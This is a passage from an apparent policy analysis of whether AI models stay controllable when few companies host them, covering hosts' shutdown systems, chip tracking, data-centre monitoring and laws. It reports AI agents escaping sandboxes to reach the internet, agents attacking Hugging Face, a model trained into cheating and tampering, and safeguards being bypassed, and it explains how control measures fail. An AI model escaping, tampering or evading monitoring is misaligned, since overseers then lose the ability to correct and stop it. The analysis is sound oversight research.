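Some employees think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep future leading models for internal use only, which would leave as few hosts as possible. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that harmed the company, and had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI replied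 that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with the argument that very large models can be controlled because few organisations can host them. If Anthropic does not think a model is safe just because it holds the weights, outsiders have little reason to think so.

### How quickly a host can stop

The best evidence for premise 5 is what the hosts did after the incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and moved staff to safety and security work.

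A host can control a model it runs only if it decides to, and its own rules may leave it unclear when it must act. Under its policy, OpenAI would "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. After the July break-in, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* asked whether the research model responsible had reached that level, and the company did not answer.

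A second escape happened on 20 September, after the new arrangements were in place. OpenAI was training an agent to answer research questions using a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering, reached the live internet and contacted another company's chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until two and a half hours later.

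OpenAI's safety case (a structured argument that an activity is safe enough) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, as OpenAI admitted in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one from scratch. Few organisations would give up such expensive work so quickly, which is a point in favour of large, closely watched hosts.

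OpenAI has since built a central halt system. *Control Room* says that the system covers every job in which a model produces output on the company's research machines, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the halt system breaks down, which addresses the failure in September, when a broken shutdown left the run going.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job. Under rules that OpenAI introduced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If an alert took 15 minutes, as in September, and staff used the full 30, the model would stop after about 46 minutes. This would have been quick enough in July, when the message board took hours to attract its first 50 agents and the attack on Hugging Face came days later. But a faster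 switch would not have helped on 27 June, when staff had an alert and decided to let the run continue.

OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access. It set its strongest models to look for ways out of the new environment, and they found weaknesses in nearly all the services that still had some outside connection, according to *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). OpenAI fixed these weaknesses. The company's thorough search is encouraging, though less so given how much it found after two earlier rounds of repairs.

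### What a pause by one host achieves

A pause gives a company time to repair its controls, but it protects people only from that company's models, and only while it lasts. While OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Early in September Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos, while OpenAI said it would at first limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted, so each had a lot to lose by falling behind.

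Customers can also switch to a competitor. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic, citing safety, refused to go along with the department. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed model when its weights came out. If each day of pause delays a release by a day, OpenAI's delay was more than a third as long as that gap. The gap probably changed little, because other closed developers kept working. If all closed developers had paused for two months while open-weight developers kept working, open-weight models might have caught up, which would have raised the number of possible hosts from a handful to thousands. A long pause by the few leading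 hosts therefore works much better if the developers just behind them also pause.

Five companies can at least reach agreement more easily than fifty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to slow down until safeguards could catch up, which helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. In December OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show at each limit that their safeguards are adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not yet specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass it.

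### One flaw, many copies

Concentrating a model among fewer hosts makes failures of control rarer but larger. Suppose the hosts run equal shares of the model's copies, and each independently has a 10 percent chance a year of a failure that affects every copy it runs.

| Number of hosts | Chance that at least one fails | Average share of copies affected | Chance that at least half the copies are affected |
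|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% | Negligible |

The average share is the same in every row, so whether concentration helps depends on how harm grows with the number of copies. One host is far safer than 50 if a single uncontrolled copy could cause a catastrophe, but it is the worst case if the danger comes from many copies working together. The agents in July together reached goals that METR thinks even long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached alone, which is some evidence for the second possibility.

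The table also simplifies how real hosts fail. A big host can afford better monitoring than a small one, so its chance of failure may be well below 10 percent. And hosts that run the same weights do not fail independently, because they share any fault in those weights.

Events in July showed how widely one flaw can spread within a host. Every agent could meet the others through a single shared service. The research model had also trained while an earlier message board was in use, and OpenAI found that some of the model's training had rewarded cheating and tampering. A fault in the training environment had probably become a tendency of the model, and therefore of every copy.

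A single company can order corrections and apply them just as widely, to every copy it runs. After July, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. It is also training new models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

Moonshot AI can do none of this for the copies of Kimi K3 that others run. The protection that made OpenAI's models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure came from the surrounding instructions and software, which are not included with downloaded weights. Some users prefer no protection. The security firm ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertise them as "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails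 Cut Both Ways*. Most people who download a model never run it at scale, and many of these models are probably small, but the figures show how little control the original developers have.

Having many hosts offers some protection against the kind of failure OpenAI had. Hosts set up their machines differently, so a weakness in one company's software service would not expose the rest. Small hosts also cannot run so many agents at once. A server with eight accelerators has memory for about 70 long conversations with Kimi K3, so 1,200 agents would need 18 such servers, more than most private hosts would rent.

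OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. The organisations that run them will then need the monitoring that OpenAI lacked in July, and most will have far smaller security teams than OpenAI's to build it.

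## What governments can see and stop through chips and data centres

When a host loses control of a model, a government may still be able to step in. Premise 6 is that governments can see the hosts and stop them. This depends partly on law and partly on whether officials can physically find and disable the machines that run very large models.

### Why governments might control AI through hardware

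Kembery was quoting *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) when he described computing power as easy to detect, withhold and count. The paper points out that data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people than chips are, and that a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication, and the production of the machines that print the finest circuits.

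The paper argues that a government can use these properties to track who develops and uses advanced AI, and to influence who gets the means to build it. But its argument for detectability is about clusters of thousands of chips, while Kimi K3 can run on eight.

### Who owns the chips and where they are

The research group Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how much arithmetic one Nvidia H100 can do per second. Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world total had passed 15 million.

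Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and mostly rent it from these companies and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. A regulator looking for the machines that run their models would therefore have to go to other companies' data centres.

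The United States has received 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counts only large clusters, found a similar split of about 75 and 15 percent, with Britain, Germany and Japan far behind. It adds that customers abroad can rent many of these machines over the internet, so a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it.

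A single data centre can be enormous. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. It is probably one of the largest in China, but has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the capacity of over 1.1 million H100s.

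These figures strongly support the idea that a government can watch most of the world's AI hardware by watching a few companies. They are less useful for finding every host. Owners other than the five big companies held 29 percent of the hardware, or about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. A server with eight B300s can run Kimi K3 and counts as about 20 H100-equivalents, so that 29 percent equals more than 200,000 such servers. The real number of suitable machines is lower, because much of this hardware is older or has too little memory, but it would still be far too many for inspectors to visit regularly.

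### How outsiders measured Horinger

Cottier and Bye did not need Huawei's cooperation to make their estimate. They bought high-resolution satellite images, identified the cooling units on and around each building, and worked out how much heat the units could remove. This gave an upper limit on how much electrical power the computers inside could use. They left out one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for modern AI servers. Coloured traces left by moving fans suggested which buildings were running, as did what looked like water vapour above one cooling tower. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held.

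Such a site also gives governments early warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, 20 months later. A government following the images would have had time to ask questions before the chips started running.

The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The difference is equivalent to more than 5,000 servers that could each run Kimi K3. Satellite images can therefore show that a huge data centre exists and roughly how big it is, but not whether it holds a few more racks than its owner declared or which models it runs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accordingly treats them as one of several methods for verifying future agreements.

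### Barnett's plan for restraining AI

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they came to think it necessary. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and builds on an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. The agreement would work as follows:

- States ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation.
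- They move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
- Devices or software on the chips check that nobody uses them for banned training, and guard against tampering.
- States track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres.
- They restrict research that would undermine the limits, such as work on more efficient training.
- Each state lets others verify all this, so that none fears a rival is cheating.

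People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a model that could, or do either after someone modifies it. A model that automates AI research would therefore count even if it were harmless in itself.

Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

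| What fails | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | People learn to fool the monitoring | States lose track of existing chips, or of new production | – |
| Limits on training | – | Developers train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms improve; new kinds of AI need less training, or models gain ability by computing longer |
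| Keeping dangerous models from existing | – | – | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can sustain itself |
| Political will | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | – |

Many of these make others worse. For example, better algorithms let people train a dangerous model on fewer chips. States then have to monitor smaller clusters, which makes inspection more intrusive and states less willing to accept it. Barnett expects governments to recognise some points of no return only after passing them, so wants them to act early.

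The plan would be politically difficult. Barnett's best precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar, but thinks they might if they saw it as necessary to avoid a catastrophe. Chips are also harder to count than missile silos, because companies buy them by the million for ordinary business.

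Some of Barnett's proposals would be useful even without a treaty. One is for states to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote cloud access instead. This would keep the hardware in a few large buildings, which would strengthen the argument that very large models can be controlled because few organisations can host them. It would also deny hospitals and universities the option of a private machine, even when they have good reasons to want one.

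### Training limits and a single copy of Kimi K3

Counting the places a government would have to search is one way to test Barnett's claim that inference is much harder to restrain than training. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents could form at most about 470 clusters of that size, or about 750,000 servers each equal to eight B300s.

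Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. That threshold is extremely strict for training, since 16 H100s would need about 500 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Three years from now, the same chips could train an equally able model in about six months if the computation needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, or in 18 years if it fell threefold a year.

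For inference, the limit is almost exactly the minimum hardware needed to run Kimi K3. The table converts several set-ups for the model into the same unit, assuming that an H200 counts as one H100 because both do arithmetic at the same speed.

| Way of running Kimi K3 | H100-equivalents | Above the limit of 16? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 accelerators, as Moonshot AI recommends, if B300s | 160 | Yes |
| 32 H100s | 32 | Yes |
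| 8 B300s | 20 | Yes |
| 16 H200s | 16 | No, exactly at it |
| 6 B300s, which would just hold the weights | 15 | No |
| 4 B200s, with the smallest compressed version | 10 | No |

Nobody has reported running the model on six B300s, and the compressed version loses some quality. But vLLM lists 16 H200s as a working set-up, and they could legally be kept in an unmonitored room. Part of the problem is that the unit measures arithmetic, while the ability to run a large model depends mainly on memory. An H200 has 76 percent more memory than an H100.

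Governments could also set a limit on memory. Barnett mentions this as a possible answer to training across many sites, and it would help with hosting too. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, which is less than the full Kimi K3 needs. A limit at that level would cover every set-up that holds the full model, but would miss compressed versions of 594 GB and 861 GB. A limit low enough to catch those would also apply to many ordinary servers.

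So Barnett's claim holds up well. Even where the limit covers a Kimi K3 server, the government still has to find undeclared ones. Officials who are restricting training can overlook thousands of single servers, because none of them can train anything dangerous yet. Officials who are trying to contain a dangerous model that already exists can't overlook them, because any one of those servers could be running it.

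### Registries and location checks

The simplest tool is a registry that lists each chip's serial number, owner and declared location, much as governments register cars. Somebody would have to update it at every sale, and an AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). Barnett thinks tracking newly made chips would be considerably easier than tracking those already sold.

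A registry records where a chip should be. To check where it is, a trusted server can send the chip a signal and time the reply:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. The smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. To make the chip seem closer, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key that identifies it and install the key in another machine near the server. The smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet to prevent a reply, though a long silence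 would give investigators a reason to look for the chip.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged that software-only location verification was feasible and relatively cheap. Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who with two colleagues compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and inventory software. They found that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still considers the signals seriously limited, and would use inspectors to follow up.

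Location checks were designed to enforce export controls, so they are only partly useful for supervising hosts. A server in Ohio would pass the check whether it was running a customer-service chatbot or a rogue copy of Kimi K3.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for such checks is the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in Congress in May 2025 and is still not law as of early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and it is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Its chances improved on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's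 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The dispute over whether tracking is feasible seems to have narrowed. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

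Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the committee's version of the bill. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to start requiring a security mechanism. It also lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted bill text supports both points.

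The requirement applies only to chips that are exported or transferred within a foreign country. This is a larger gap for the argument about hosts, because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, where the bill would not require any check.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers can expose a smuggling route, but they are a police method for suspicious shipments and do not show where chips are once installed. No government is publicly known to routinely check the location of working chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that could be ready in about a year, so the obstacle is now more political than technical.

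### Knowing what a chip is doing

Barnett's regime also needs a way to tell training from inference without reading everybody's data. One clue is traffic between chips. In training, thousands of accelerators constantly exchange corrections to the parameters, while separate copies of a finished model need little communication with each other. Reinforcement learning makes this clue less reliable, because the model spends much of its training time producing answers, which looks like ordinary use. Barnett expects that the line between training and inference may blur.

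Detecting a dangerous model in use is harder still. An inspector would have to recognise forbidden tasks, such as designing a biological weapon, or verify that a chip runs only approved models. Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights produced an answer is a step towards such verification. Barnett says such mechanisms must get beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by states.

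If states don't trust the monitoring, they can switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the power is off. This needs no new technology, but it ends all the legitimate work the chips were doing, so a government would be unlikely to choose it except in an emergency.

Location checks could also become a way to stop machines. Barnett proposes that new chips work only while their location can be securely verified, so a chip in an unapproved place would shut itself down. But whoever runs the system could disable other countries' computers, and foreign buyers might look for another supplier.

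### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. Senators asked him in particular about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department was also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

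Huang's testimony shows that smuggling happens, but not how much. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) count more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so the two estimates are broadly compatible.

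Trade records provide independent evidence that chips are being smuggled into China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

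For large training runs, chip smuggling is a serious but limited problem, because China remains far behind in total computing power despite it. Smuggling matters more for hosting, because the median estimate of smuggled chips is enough for 33,000 servers that could each run Kimi K3, and these chips lack the sales records that a registry would rely on. The Chinese government may know where many of them are, but other governments probably don't. American enforcement is also thin. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the responsible agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as "extremely constrained".

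Companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. Scott told the hearing of reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A rule issued by BIS (2026) in November requires data centres that use controlled chips to have a licence to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is aimed at large customers, and the computing power of one rented server may well not count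 as "significant".

### Older chips, Huawei's chips and scattered training

Any new security mechanism would reach chips already in use slowly, if at all, but those chips' share of total computing power is shrinking quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for two years, today's chips would make up only about a sixth of the total (1 ÷ 2.5²). A government that wanted to watch large training runs could therefore leave the old chips alone. But all of today's chips could still run models, and Barnett notes that enough untracked chips can defeat a regime even when most chips are easy to track.

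Huawei's chips are outside any system that depends on Nvidia's cooperation. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei also has few chips to spare for other countries. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad. Foreign buyers who dislike American tracking therefore have no large alternative supplier yet.

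That production is still plenty for hosting very large models. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, according to Cottier and Bye. The Chinese government can supervise those chips if it chooses to. Whether they are a gap in oversight therefore depends on which government is trying to supervise them, and on whether China and the United States would share what they see.

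Spreading training over many sites could weaken even the strongest part of hardware control. Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips exchange so much data. Barnett cites research by leading companies and small groups that reduces this traffic. If the methods lost no efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need about 2,000 clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring. A private group would struggle to keep 2,000 sites secret, but a state might manage it, and a developer could use fewer sites by training for longer. Barnett suggests lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins, asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, or having intelligence agencies search for the sites, but a competent adversary might disguise the transfers.

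### Large operations and single copies

A host's visibility depends on how much it runs. The table compares four activities on the same scale, assuming each server has eight B300s and draws 14 kilowatts.

| Activity | Servers | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 1,600 | 32,000 | 22 megawatts |
| Serving a million long conversations with Kimi K3 at once | At least 1,600 | At least 32,000 | At least 22 megawatts |
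| Running 1,200 agents, as in July's attack on Hugging Face | 18 | 360 | 250 kilowatts |
| Running one private copy of Kimi K3 | 1 | 20 | 14 kilowatts |

Governments have a good chance of finding the two largest operations, because these need a big grid connection, a lot of cooling and more hardware than almost anyone can buy unnoticed. A public service also has to advertise to customers. A government can order such a site to shut down or block it from getting more chips, though blocking new chips doesn't affect the ones it already has. Premise 6 is fairly sound here for a government that has authority over the site.

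The 18 servers are a more worrying case. They would fit in a few racks of an ordinary data centre, and satellite images could not distinguish them from other customers' equipment. A registry with reliable location checks would show who owned them and where they were, but not that the agents had begun to attack another company. Even OpenAI, which was running the agents, took days to respond in July.

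Governments mostly can't detect a single copy with any of these tools. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so a server running a very large model is surrounded by similar machines doing other work. The owner of a rented server at least knows who pays for it, but if the user bought the server before any registry existed, a government may have nobody to ask about it.

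## Overseeing the companies that host the models

Officials who find a server still need legal power to question its owner, inspect the model and order a shutdown. They can usefully demand different things from different kinds of host. Developers such as Anthropic run models they trained themselves. Cloud and inference companies sell access to models running on their accelerators, often without having trained any. Other organisations run a copy of a model only for their own staff.

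| Host | Example | What a regulator can ask for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own model | Anthropic with Claude Fable 5 | Safety tests, protection of the weights, incident reports, access for inspectors | The most capable models may never go on sale |
| Cloud or inference company | Fireworks AI with Kimi K3 | Identity checks, monitoring of use, withdrawal of a model | Customers can move to another host |
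| Organisation with a private copy | A bank with Kimi K3 on its own server | Registration, basic security, incident reports | The regulator may not know about the copy |

Some companies belong in more than one row. Google, for example, trains its own models and also rents out accelerators.

### What the law requires of developers

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce any risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Developers may sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code gives them five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models for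 its own tests, fine developers, and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so its training would have passed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion)). Moonshot AI trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on nearly that many. The Act's exemptions for open models do not cover models with systemic risk, so the Commission could probably tell Moonshot AI to withdraw Kimi K3 from the European market, but it could not recover copies already downloaded. The Act may also miss models that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

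California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their models. It applies most fully to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and summarise for the state the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let it block a model.

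Federal oversight is still largely voluntary. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a way for developers to work with the government on releasing new models but did not require them to take part.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, proposed stricter duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model substantially riskier than their public ones. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, work with the company's most capable models and publish a review.

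Anthropic's framework leaves open how a government should stop dangerous models. One option would let an agency fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models and, in extreme cases, restrict the use of a model already deployed. To prevent abuse, the agency might need a court's approval and have to base its decision on specific violations or an evaluator's findings rather than its own assessment of the risk. The framework does not explicitly let the agency halt training, although the second escape by an OpenAI model in 2026 happened during a training run.

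Both the framework and California's law also define incidents narrowly. They cover loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They cover a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have argued that July's attack on Hugging Face was neither kind of incident. The framework is stricter than California's law on stolen weights, because it would require a developer to report the theft whether or not anyone was harmed.

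In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. It would also override some state laws, which under the June framework was acceptable only if federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would reword the part on state laws.

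These laws and proposals mostly concern developers. Anthropic's framework would not require a company that only hosts Kimi K3 to publish a risk report, no matter how many customers it had.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest test of a government's power over a single host came in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

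On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone.

The department eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more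 often. Anthropic promised to give the government more early access to new models and their safeguards.

The order is good evidence for premise 6 for closed models. With a letter to one company, the government cut off access to a leading model worldwide on the same day. It could not have cut off access to Kimi K3 by sending Moonshot AI a letter after the company had published the model's weights.

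But the order only restricted who could use the models. It did not require Anthropic to stop running them or delete the weights, and it did not bar the company's American staff from using them. If one of the models had been resisting its operators from inside the company, the order would not have stopped it, so a government facing that danger would need a different order and perhaps a different law.

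The legal basis was weak even for restricting access. The Commerce Department relied on its power to control exports, but it had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown adds that Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers from the model but never see its weights, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology itself. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. But under the existing rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of its source code.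 The essay concludes that the same reasoning should apply to a model's answers.

Anthropic complied at once, but a customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. If a company refused to comply and a court ruled in its favour, the government could lose days or weeks in an emergency.

The speed of the order also left little time to check the evidence. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order kept very little from attackers. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required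 to.

### The companies that host Kimi K3

Kimi K3 had many commercial hosts as soon as Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (Zhang, 2026) lists Fireworks AI, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean among the companies that were ready that day. Modal, another cloud company, also offered the model. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), seven providers offered it on release day through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to different hosts. DeepInfra, itself a host, later put the number at more than 15.

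Some of these companies had help from Moonshot AI. In *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, Baseten thanks it for early access to the weights, and Together AI has a partnership with it that also covers future models. But a host could manage without this help. Umans, which had no deal with Moonshot AI, had the model running before the day ended.

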